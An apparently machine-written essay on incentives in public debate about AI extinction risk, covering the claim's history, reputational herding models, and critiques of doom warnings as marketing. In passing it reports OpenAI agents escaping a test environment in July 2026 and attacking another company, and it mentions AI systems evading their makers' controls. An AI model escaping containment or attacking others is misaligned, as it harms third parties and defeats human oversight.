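# Incentives and participation in public debate about AI existential risk

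## The people who argue about AI extinction, and how the claim's standing changed

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. People who warn of it are usually worried about superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms humans at nearly every kind of thinking. They claim that companies are on course to build such systems without knowing how to control them, and that the result could kill everyone.

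The concerned are people who think this risk is large enough to guide policy now, whatever probability they give it. Sceptics think it is negligible, or too speculative to guide policy. A person's own estimate of the risk is called, in slang, their p(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several: 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, up to 20 percent from Elon Musk, and 25 percent from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei's number was for things going "really, really badly", which is not quite the same as extinction. Some people reject the numbers but still worry, a position that fits neither label comfortably. Big Technology's newsletter essay *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* dismisses the percentages as guesswork but calls it unwise to discount the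 fear completely.

The debate also involves two research communities. AI safety centres on loss of control and catastrophe, while AI ethics centres on harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. The names are confusing because "AI safety", read literally, should cover both. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that it should, so that work on biased algorithms would count as safety research. They also show that researchers often use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems, and this narrow sense is the usual one in public debate.

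Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, criticize the labels "AI safety" and "AI ethics" because caring about future generations is itself an ethical position, and a biased policing tool is a safety problem for the people it misjudges. They trace much of the disagreement to different estimates of whether anyone will be able to build uncontrollable AI. AI safety researchers generally think someone eventually will, while AI ethics researchers generally put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. But they count more than two camps, since people who agree about extinction still disagree about open-source models or how much AI companies gain from talk of catastrophe.

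Neither the AI safety community nor the AI ethics community is small. Roytburg and Miller (2025) identified 6,442 relevant papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They classed 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics, and only 609 as a mixture. Their safety category includes technical work on robustness as well as existential risk, so the count doesn't measure how many researchers fear extinction.

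### Who takes part, and where

Many of the most prominent warnings come from people who work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government for international safeguards that would let countries slow automated AI research together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* (2026). Academic machine-learning researchers are on both sides of the debate, and several have switched.

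Non-profits do much of the organising. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked on the problem the longest. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety each produced an open letter in 2023. ControlAI campaigns for an outright ban on superintelligent AI. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its representative Miotti describes sharing a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. The opposing side includes AI ethics scholars such as the linguist Emily Bender, and public intellectuals such as the computer scientist and podcaster Cal Newport. Journalists both cover the debate and take part in it.

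The places where these people argue differ in what readers take for granted. Very long arguments appear on LessWrong, a forum of the "rationalist" movement that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, and on the EA Forum, which serves effective altruism, an overlapping movement that applies similar reasoning to charity. Lab staff address outsiders mostly on X. Substack newsletters and podcasts host planned debates. Shapira, for example, made the case to the sceptical readers of a newsletter on global politics in *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates. The arguments reach academic journals more slowly.

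Material moves quickly between these venues. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) covers one week in September 2026 in which staff at Anthropic and OpenAI posted on X, Business Insider collected the posts, Hinton commented to the BBC, and reporters asked President Trump about the risk of extinction. The same claim reached audiences with different prevailing opinions. Whether a view is mainstream or contrarian depends on those opinions, so a claim about extinction that is a platitude on LessWrong can be embarrassing to make in a university department.

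### From fringe concern to front page

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that machines able to improve themselves would soon far surpass human intelligence, and called this an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the Singularity Institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion. The institute, a non-profit, later became MIRI.

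In the 2000s, AI extinction was a fringe concern, and leading AI researchers treated it as one. In 2008 the AAAI, the main American association for AI research, convened a panel of leading researchers. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested outreach to tell people how unlikely these outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable, but it also wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave.

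Five years later, Selman reported in the slides for *Intelligence Explosion* that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their view of the warnings, which in 2009 had come from outside the field and had seemed alarmist. The main reason Selman gave was that machine perception had started to work.

Respected people and institutions took up the subject in the same years. A timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists the founding of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk in 2012. It also includes a 2014 article by Stephen Hawking, two other physicists and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Musk's gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a dry book that became a hit, in 2014. It argues that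 AI would come to far surpass people and then probably wipe them out.

David Krueger saw the reaction to the book from inside a leading deep-learning group at the University of Montreal. In the memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls that labmates had barely thought about extinction before it appeared. Krueger thinks AI researchers engaged afterwards only because the press coverage made them feel they had to defend themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning and Krueger's supervisor at the time, attributed the worry to people reading too much science fiction. An email thread on the subject drew 66 replies.

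By 2016, open mockery had given way to polite dismissal. The second part of *Diary of a Doomer* describes conference small talk in which strangers heard that Krueger was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, said that was cool, and moved on to their own work on computer vision. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Krueger took a side in the debate and is writing from memory, which makes his verdict that none of the critics' arguments were very good less reliable. But the outline of his account matches that of Selman, who had sat with the sceptics.

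Two open letters in 2023 took the claim well beyond research circles. In March, the Future of Life Institute asked labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bristow and colleagues report that the letter received over 30,000 signatures, as well as deeply felt criticism from researchers who thought it overlooked harms AI was already causing. In *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger (2023) described the White House press secretary laughing when asked whether it was crazy to worry that literally everyone on Earth would die.

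Then on 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. The organisers wanted to make the claim easier to say. Their LessWrong post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of bringing the risk further into the "Overton window", the range of positions that people can hold without political cost, and the statement's preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted, said that people can find it difficult to voice such concerns. Suspicion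 arrived within hours. Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked the same day whether it was a marketing ploy. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, nonetheless repeated the warning to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?*

Attention then declined enough that the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy devoted a podcast to the silence, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). The decline was uneven. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and a LessWrong post, *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, celebrated its seventh place on the New York Times combined nonfiction list. The book's reception was mixed. Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in the New York Times, while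 the Guardian made it a book of the day.

By autumn 2026, the claim that AI could cause human extinction was front-page political news. The immediate trigger came when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning. In *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, Mason (2026) described AI safety as being at the centre of the national conversation that week. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence.

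The September post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that a nearly identical resignation post from OpenAI drew 6.1 million in May 2024, and a similar one from Anthropic about a million in February 2026. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to the public having meanwhile turned against data centres. Polls first showed majority opposition in February and March 2026, and by September 64 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought rapid building was not a good thing. This explanation is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from that of the summer's other news, above all the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in July and their attack on another company. The argument was still recognisably the one in Bostrom's book, but the technology and the public mood had changed since 2023.

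### Where the claim is still contrarian

The change is nearly complete inside the frontier labs. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on aligning AI with human interests, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and kept working there. Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, and Altman and Musk endorsed the position, according to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*. No Meta executive had joined the 2023 statement, but Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported a warning about loss of control from Meta's chief AI officer in November 2026. By contrast, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies chips, said a slowdown would not happen.

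The US government is divided over whether AI poses a risk of extinction. Trump said he had no concerns when asked about it. An industry source told the Los Angeles Times that most of the administration was "accelerationist", but that the Treasury secretary was among those who were worried. In Congress, a bill to put auditors inside AI labs brought together Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican. An official who fears extinction therefore shares that concern with respected figures in Congress, but is probably in a minority at the White House.

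The left is also divided. Common Dreams, a progressive outlet, devoted its November story to calls for a halt. Two months earlier, Branko Marcetic had argued in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) that nobody needs to wait for a future catastrophe when AI is already doing damage in health care and war. Digital-rights groups can be even more hostile to the extinction warnings. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compared the warnings with the tobacco companies' campaign to manufacture doubt.

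One result is that both sides can sincerely feel outnumbered. In 2009 experts opposed the people who were worried about extinction, and Krueger remembers ridicule from nearly everyone in the field. Ball complains in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026) that journalists now accept the warnings because they come from the people who make the technology, and that hardly anyone examines whether that is a good reason.

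People inside and outside AI labs can understand the same p(doom) differently. Axios observes that inside a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Outsiders hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety give a 10 percent chance of a crash before take-off.

### Truth, motive and reply

People who argue publicly about AI extinction constantly confuse three questions: whether AI could end humanity, why a given person says it could, and why other people answer, laugh or keep quiet. Usually they treat an answer about someone's motive as an answer about whether the claim is true.

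In *Will AI Kill You?*, Singal writes that many of the people concerned about AI extinction come from the rationalist and effective altruist subcultures, whose members can be odd, and that critics use this oddness as a shortcut for discounting the claim. Singal, who discloses donating to effective altruist causes, replies that the oddness has no bearing on whether they are right. The same is true of interests. Huang has more reason than almost anyone to want calm and so shouldn't be treated as a neutral judge, but that doesn't show that calm is mistaken. Big Technology's essay notes that people who warn about AI can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs by speaking out, and that this does not invalidate their warnings.

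A speaker's motive still matters to people who can't assess the argument themselves and have to rely on testimony. Suppose a researcher would warn the public nine times in ten if the danger were real and three times in ten if it were not. The warning is then evidence of danger, because it is three times as likely if the danger is real. If fame or money would lead the researcher to give the same warning nine times in ten either way, hearing it should neither raise nor lower a listener's estimate of the danger. Exposing a motive can therefore cancel a warning's value as evidence, but it doesn't turn the warning into evidence of safety or weaken any argument the speaker gave.

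Lichtenberg borrows Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen with a true warning as easily as a false one, so a hundred million views are weak evidence about whether the warning is correct.

Silence is the hardest of the three to interpret. Krueger, who was at the conference in 2016, still does not know whether the strangers who changed the subject had a good rebuttal but did not think it worth the time, had no rebuttal, or had no interest in anything outside their own research.

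## When it pays to agree and when it pays to dissent

Economists have studied when people dissent and when they conform, mostly in fields such as stock analysis and corporate investment, where a career depends on seeming well informed. They call it herding when someone states the common view for the sake of reputation, against their own evidence, and anti-herding when someone states an uncommon view for the same reason. Both can look like sincere opinion to an observer, so much of this work consists of mathematical models that show when each would benefit the speaker.

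### Why the second expert copies the first

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models two managers who decide one after the other whether to invest. Each has private information about how the investment will turn out. "Smart" managers get useful information and "dumb" ones get noise, but nobody knows which type they are. The managers want potential employers, who see both decisions and eventually the result, to think they are smart, and they don't care about profit.

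Suppose the first manager invests and the second has bad news about the investment. The model assumes that smart managers tend to see the same things and so make the same mistakes. Contradicting the first manager therefore looks bad before anyone knows who was right. If half of all managers are smart, and two smart ones always receive the same information, then open disagreement proves that at least one of them is dumb. The chance that the second manager is smart falls from a half to a third. If the second manager copies the first, it stays at a half, and if the investment fails, the two share the blame, since bad luck could have misled two smart people. *How will they fare on “Judgment Day”?* (Oprea, 2016) quotes John Maynard Keynes, who made the same point in 1936 when he wrote that it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

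The second manager's bad news never reaches anyone else, which is what makes herding costly for everybody but the manager.

Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed that herding is more common than this model suggests. Their comment on it, also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment* (2000), proves that herding occurs even when smart people don't make the same mistakes, as long as being right helps a manager's reputation and the first manager's choice has already shifted the odds.

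Their later paper *Reputational cheap talk* (2006) gives a condition for honest reporting that can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an expert's private evidence points to the right one 70 percent of the time. The audience starts out 80 percent confident in one answer. An expert whose evidence points to the other should still think the popular answer 63 percent likely. Reporting that evidence would mean supporting the less likely answer, so the expert does better by pretending to have found what the audience expected. In this example, honesty is the better strategy only while the audience's confidence is between 30 and 70 percent.

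Audiences can anticipate these incentives and discount what they hear. *Professional advice* (2006) models experts whose evidence varies in strength and finds that they can credibly send at most two distinct messages. An expert can convey which way the evidence points but not how strongly. When experts speak in turn and hear those before them, the opinions already given eventually outweigh anything the next expert knows. From then on every expert repeats the prevailing view, and listeners stop learning before they reach certainty. If people state their p(doom) under similar pressures, listeners may learn little from a figure such as 15 percent beyond whether the speaker is more or less worried than they had expected.

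### Sharing the credit

Dissent becomes rewarding when those who turn out to be right must split a prize. Suppose ten experts compete for 100 units of credit, to be shared equally among those who are proved right. All ten think a view is 80 percent likely to be true, and nine have already backed it. If the tenth joins them, the expected reward is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the tenth dissents, it is 0.2 × 100 = 20. So the tenth expert gains by publicly arguing against a view he or she thinks is probably right.

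A penalty for being wrong alone can reverse this result. Dissenters are wrong 80 percent of the time, so a penalty of 15 reduces their average payoff by 12, from 20 to 8, the same as for conformity. Any larger penalty makes conformity the better choice. If experts who were wrong together received the same penalty as lone dissenters, it would have to reach 20 before the two choices were equal. Shared blame therefore makes conformity attractive at a smaller penalty.

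Even with no penalty for dissent, its expected payoff falls as more experts choose it. When two experts dissent, each expects 0.2 × 50 = 10, and each of the eight who conform expects 0.8 × 12.5 = 10, so nobody gains by switching sides. An outsider counting public positions would see a field split eight to two, although all ten experts hold the same opinion.

Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, got a similar result by changing how the market values experts. In their model, an expert is worth most when no other expert is smart. If being the only smart expert is valuable enough, the second expert always opposes the first; otherwise, herding may occur.

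The desire for a good reputation also pulls numerical forecasts towards the consensus, while the desire to win a contest pushes them away from it. Suppose the consensus is that the economy will grow by 2 percent, and a forecaster's private data, which are about as reliable as the consensus, point to 4. The honest forecast is the average, 3. In *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a forecaster whom the market takes at face value does better by forecasting 2.5. The market would then infer that the private data had pointed to 3, which is the growth the forecaster actually expects. In a winner-take-all contest, the forecaster should instead say more than 3, because fewer rivals would share the prize if growth turned out high. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2013), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, combined both motives in one model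 and found that forecasters tell the truth only when the two exactly cancel.

The evidence from finance leans towards exaggeration. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which high forecasts tended to be too high, which fits the contest model better than herding. But people are more honest than they are in the models. In the laboratory experiment *Looking into Crystal Balls*, many participants reported truthfully even when lying would have benefited them. The people judging them also overreacted to accuracy, apparently because they took accurate reports to be honest, and this reduced the reward for lying.

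The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* implies that experts with high reputations follow the crowd less, because they trust their own information and can survive a mistake. This gives weaker experts a reason to fake dissent. Ottaviani and Sørensen's comment describes an equilibrium in which some less promising experts contradict their predecessors to pass for better ones. *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* describes careerists who contradict public information too often, and some who refuse free advice so that others see them acting alone. Because both insightful experts and their imitators dissent, boldness is only weak evidence of insight.

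### When nobody can check the answer

In most of these models, experts are rewarded after the truth comes out, but that can't work for arguments about extinction. If the people who are concerned are right, there may be nobody left to give them credit. If nothing terrible has happened by 2040, that won't prove wrong someone who put the risk at 10 percent, and they can also say that the warnings helped. To compare professions, Oprea models reputations that depend partly on what colleagues did and partly on outcomes. For people who argue about extinction, outcomes barely count yet. The dissenter's reward of 20 units and everyone else's 8 therefore disappear, leaving only the rewards the audience gives now.

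Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, explain why audiences reward agreement even when they only want accurate information. People who can't check a report judge its source partly by whether the report fits what they already believe. For example, a reader might be 90 percent sure that AI poses no threat of extinction, and think a commentator is equally likely to be good (right 90 percent of the time) or useless (right half the time). If the commentator warns of extinction, the reader should lower their estimate of the chance that the commentator is good from 50 percent to about 26 percent. If the commentator is reassuring, the reader should raise it to about 62 percent. A reader who starts out 90 percent sure of the threat should make the same adjustments in reverse.

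Media companies that want to look accurate therefore slant towards what their customers already believe. According to Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, which summarizes the argument, they may hold back a story they think is true. The model doesn't require anyone to be dishonest about their goals or hostile to unwelcome views.

The slant should shrink when people get independent evidence about the truth. Nobody could observe extinction and then report it, but people can observe smaller things that bear on it, such as whether AI systems evade their makers' controls. A small example is the progress in machine perception that Selman says changed researchers' minds after 2009. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may be a larger one, but this is hard to tell because such events also change what audiences want to hear. Commentators who follow the evidence and those who follow their audience will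 then shift their positions in the same direction.

Experts may also have reason to dissent when the audience is unlikely to learn the truth. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2025), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, model two experts who speak at the same time, one of whom has the better reputation. In these conditions, the more reputable expert may contradict the other, even against his or her own evidence. The audience can't tell who is right, so the disagreement makes both experts harder to judge and the more reputable one stays ahead. This happens only if experts care how they compare with each other and start with unequal reputations. The model might describe an eminent professor who dismisses a younger researcher's warning, or a famous pessimist who dismisses a younger optimist. It offers a possible motive in both cases but no evidence that either person has it.

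### Bensinger's map of incentives

If approval is the main reward, each speaker's incentives depend on whose approval they need. Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI, tried to assess these incentives group by group in a 2023 comment on the EA Forum. He was an interested party. He was replying to a charge that MIRI was in the business of making people pessimistic, and he concluded that incentives mostly ran against MIRI's view. His comment is based on guesses and inside knowledge rather than data.

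Bensinger estimated that machine-learning researchers had the strongest incentive to argue that their own work was not dangerous. The wish to sound moderate weakened this incentive a little, so they would admit to minor risks. That wish also encouraged them to avoid the subject, but Bensinger thought they avoided it more because they lacked an easy rebuttal, since people enjoy mocking views they can quickly refute.

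This fits the AAAI panel's scepticism in 2009 and Krueger's memories of the field. But incentives did not stop Hinton and Bengio from signing the extinction statement within months of Bensinger's comment. Their reputations could survive it, as the herding models predict for early dissenters. The same pattern would also appear if the most accomplished people had simply understood the evidence first. By 2026, many lab employees were calling for safeguards and the description no longer fitted frontier labs well, though employees face other pressures, from employers as well as peers.

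Bensinger thought that academics outside machine learning gained by sounding normal, and had a strong reason to ignore AI existential risk because papers on it were hard to publish in top journals and conferences. Roytburg and Miller's count of safety papers suggests that publishing has become easier in computer science, although much safety work need not mention extinction. The count doesn't show that a philosopher or an economist could build a career on the subject.

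Journalists were supposed to gain from sensational claims of both kinds, probably more from frightening ones, while respected newspapers also wanted to agree with academics. This is the weakest part of the map, because an incentive to alarm and an incentive to be respectable would together explain almost any article, and Bensinger admitted not knowing how the two would balance. Ball's complaint that journalists defer to the people who build AI suggests that the two incentives can also stop conflicting, since a journalist can be both alarming and respectable once lab chiefs predict disaster.

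MIRI grew out of a circle of techno-optimists, made up of transhumanists, who hope to improve human beings with technology, and libertarians who distrusted regulation. The circle rewarded people for saying that progress was safe and should go faster, and MIRI itself began with the aim of building advanced AI as quickly as possible. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky decided within a few years that this was dangerous, and the institute's first big donor, the investor Peter Thiel, later withdrew because its outlook had become too gloomy.

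If that history is right, the people who first made the modern case for extinction risk were arguing against their friends and a major funder, which is evidence against the idea that the worry arose because it won approval. It is much weaker evidence about the people who joined later, when the worry had its own audience and funders. The account also comes from an employee of the organisation in question.

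### The pull towards a medium-sized p(doom)

Bensinger wrote that effective altruists faced one set of incentives around 2010 and nearly the opposite set by 2023. In 2010, talking about AI killing everyone made a person sound like a crank and did nothing for the movement's work on malaria and factory farming. By 2023, the movement's leaders and largest funders were very worried about AI, so others had an incentive to look worried too, though not as worried as MIRI. The best position was a "medium-sized" probability, high enough to justify working on the problem and low enough to seem sensible. Bensinger thought even 10 percent could sound crazy to machine-learning researchers.

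*Professional advice* describes a mechanism in which experts lean towards their audience's view when the audience is nearly sure of it, but pretend to have seen more moderate evidence than they have when the audience is undecided. People who want to impress a divided movement would then avoid putting the risk at either 1 percent or 95 percent.

The numbers that Axios collected from Hinton, Musk and Amodei all fell between 10 and 25 percent. This is weak evidence for the sweet spot Bensinger described, because three prominent men are a tiny, hand-picked sample and none of them obviously depends on effective altruists for approval. Sincere uncertainty also produces middling numbers. A better test would compare what the same people say under their own names and anonymously, a method that Marinovic and colleagues discuss for economic forecasters. If the desire for approval draws effective altruists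 toward middling numbers, their anonymous answers should include more very low and very high numbers than their signed ones.

Bensinger described social incentives that varied between groups. Some groups of friends within effective altruism looked down on anyone who thought AI risk worth considering, and others on anyone whose p(doom) was below 90 percent. Overall, Bensinger thought that social incentives probably produced somewhat more arguments against AI risk than for it, at least among intellectuals, and that the effect was too small to stop people from judging the arguments themselves. This seems about right given such mixed evidence, except that most of the public never examines the arguments and goes by who is making them.

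### Dissent among the concerned

Inside a community built around the risk, the audience starts from the opposite opinion, so offering reassurance should put a speaker at a disadvantage. A LessWrong post, *You’re allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, describes something similar. Its author worries that a mood of urgency distorts people's thinking and that the social world around AI risk makes it harder for them to change their minds. The example is a safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want, would be solved by default. Friends kept replying that the researcher surely couldn't be more than 99 percent certain, and suggested continuing to work for the sake of the remaining 1 percent.

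The post's author concedes that the friends had a point, because 1 percent of an enormous loss is still enormous, but was troubled that they skipped the interesting part. If the researcher was right, the community's top priority was perhaps a hundred times less important than it had seemed, and nobody wanted to discuss that. The response removed any reason to take the researcher's opinion seriously, though it did not punish the researcher for holding it.

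The post is one person's impression, and it got a mild reception. A commenter objected that alignment by default was a minority opinion and that nobody knew how hard the problem was. The author mostly agreed, and other readers argued at length about whether AI would have any reason to keep humans alive. People who fear being shunned don't usually get such a long and courteous discussion, but those who expected a worse reception may never have posted.

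Alex Turner's case shows how much can depend on belonging to the LessWrong community. Turner was one of the site's highest-scoring users and told Shapira in 2026 that, until about early 2023, it had been central to Turner's career in alignment research and worldview. Turner spent summers in Berkeley among friends and felt better understood there. As late as 2021, Turner put the likelihood that advanced AI would end in catastrophe at 80 to 85 percent. Then Quintin Pope, a fellow student at Oregon State University, began sharing ambitious documents that pointed out what Turner came to see as real confusions in the usual argument for catastrophe. Turner now thinks that technical alignment has gone very well, has called some of Yudkowsky's claims bogus, and no longer uses the site.

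People leave forums for many reasons, so the departure alone doesn't show that LessWrong punishes dissent. Turner and Pope had published their alternative theory there, and Shapira, who holds Yudkowsky's views, invited Turner on to argue about them. The clearer lesson is that disagreement puts more at risk when the same few hundred people are someone's colleagues, friends and readers than it would in a large profession, even if they are all polite about it. Turner was also unusually willing to take such risks, having just resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon.

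### Contrarians about contrarians

People who pride themselves on independent thought can find agreeing with the majority embarrassing in itself. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described the result in a 2010 LessWrong essay, *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism*. He observed that the newly rich show off their money, while families with old money don't bother because nobody would mistake them for poor. Opinions can work the same way. Uneducated people hold some simple view, educated people reject it to show that they are educated, and a few very confident people return to something like the simple view because they no longer fear being taken for uneducated. Alexander called this last group meta-contrarians.

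AI extinction is easy to fit into this pattern. People who know AI only from films fear killer robots. Educated people regard this as science fiction, which is how Bengio once explained the worry. LessWrong readers know those objections and are afraid anyway. Someone can then stand out among them by saying that alignment is turning out to be easy.

The pattern explains why people on every side of the extinction debate can feel that their views are daring. But it fits almost any opinion, since one can always add a layer, and a view's place in the sequence does not affect whether it is true. The pattern is mostly useful for self-examination. Someone drawn to a view about AI can ask how much of the attraction comes from not wanting to be mistaken for the sort of person who holds the opposite one.

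### How vanity can help a field

Wanting to stand out can be good for knowledge. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher considered scientists who could attack a problem by either of two methods, one more promising than the other. Extra workers improve a method's chances, but each adds less than the one before. If every scientist wants only to back the method most likely to succeed, they all choose the same one. The field would be better off with a few people on the less promising method, in case the favourite fails. Scientists who want the prize for themselves will spread out without anyone telling them to, because once the popular method is crowded enough, each newcomer has a better chance of winning the prize with the other method.

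The ten experts with 100 units of credit behave this way. If they cared only about backing the more likely view, all ten would choose it. But because they compete for credit, two of them back the other view, which gives them a strong reason to look for evidence the majority has missed. The majority will be wrong one time in five, and when it is, someone will already have been working on the alternative.

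The argument applies only partly to AI risk. Kitcher's scientists choose what to work on, and a person can honestly spend years on a theory they think will probably fail. Public commentators tell people what to believe, so a commentator who overstates a minority view to get attention misleads listeners, even if the field gains a useful critic. Kitcher's scientists also get their prize when a method works. Commentators on AI risk have no such result to wait for, so a dissenter can get attention for a position without testing it. Some funders have tried to address this by offering prizes for good criticism.

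## The view that warnings of extinction serve those who give them

Prizes for criticism are small next to the fortunes people are making from AI, and many sceptics think those fortunes reward the people who warn of extinction. Some of these sceptics do not accuse anyone of lying. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. He asks why a senior employee would announce, apparently with the company's approval, that its work might kill everyone, and concludes that such announcements are good for business.

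### Danger as advertisement

Seymour calls the pattern "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Anyone who warns that a product could end humanity assumes that the product is, or soon will be, extraordinarily powerful. A listener can dismiss the frightening conclusion but still accept the flattering assumption, and infer that a machine able to destroy everyone must also be worth a large share of society's resources.

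Critics said much the same about the extinction statement in 2023. Bender told The Atlantic that the talk of extinction "makes the product seem more powerful" (*AI Doomerism Is a Decoy*, 2023). Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who thought frightening customers would not hurt OpenAI because it was selling fearsome power. It also cites Joseph Bernstein's argument that people who blamed Brexit and Trump's 2016 victory on Facebook disinformation were unintentionally supporting the company's pitch to advertisers that it could change minds.

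Seymour adds that the danger also becomes a reason to build AI. The argument is that if conscientious people don't develop it, less scrupulous people will, so whoever fears AI most should be given the money to make it. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 fits this description quite well. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company presented the sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, and it courts business customers by stressing how careful it is.

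On this view, the labs' owners would benefit most from the warnings. *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (Khaleej Times, 2026) includes a Reuters calculation that Anthropic's seven founders held shares worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. If labs give warnings because they hope to gain such wealth, we would expect them to warn most when they are raising money, and investors to pay more after hearing the warnings.

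Some warnings have come close to fundraising, which fits this view, but the big labs have been raising money almost continuously, so a warning at any time would probably have come close to a funding round. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, reported that just after raising $65 billion and filing a confidential draft for its share sale, Anthropic suggested the world should have the option of slowing down. The September warnings came weeks before the public filing. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* called that timing "curious" and claimed that doom excites investors.

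Share prices are a better test, but the evidence from them is mixed. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called on labs to slow down, AI shares fell around the world. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* reported a 6 percent drop in an index of chip makers, and shares in SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2 percent. If the warning had worked as an advertisement, shares should have risen. However, many of the companies whose shares fell sell equipment to the labs, and Anthropic had no public share price yet.

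Private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion by June. By early October, after the warnings, prospective buyers were discussing valuations of up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They lowered their estimates after the company briefed them on its finances, and again after technology shares fell in November. Anthropic still raised more than $107 billion, and its shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on the first day, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported. The warnings therefore did not ruin the sale, but it is much harder to show that they helped, because revenue was also growing fast, by 45 percent in the third quarter alone.

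The prospectus is also ambiguous evidence. Anthropic devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including existential ones, while SpaceX's prospectus devoted 38 of more than 250. But Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Lawyers have good reason to write them, since shareholders may sue over a risk that a company omitted but are unlikely to sue over one that never materialised.

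The tone of those pages may matter more than their number. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the danger seriously, complained that the company played it down by mentioning existential risk only briefly, treating the control of AI mostly as a routine problem, and trying to sound like a normal business. If he is right, Anthropic's advisers thought that talk of extinction would put investors off, which is the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts.

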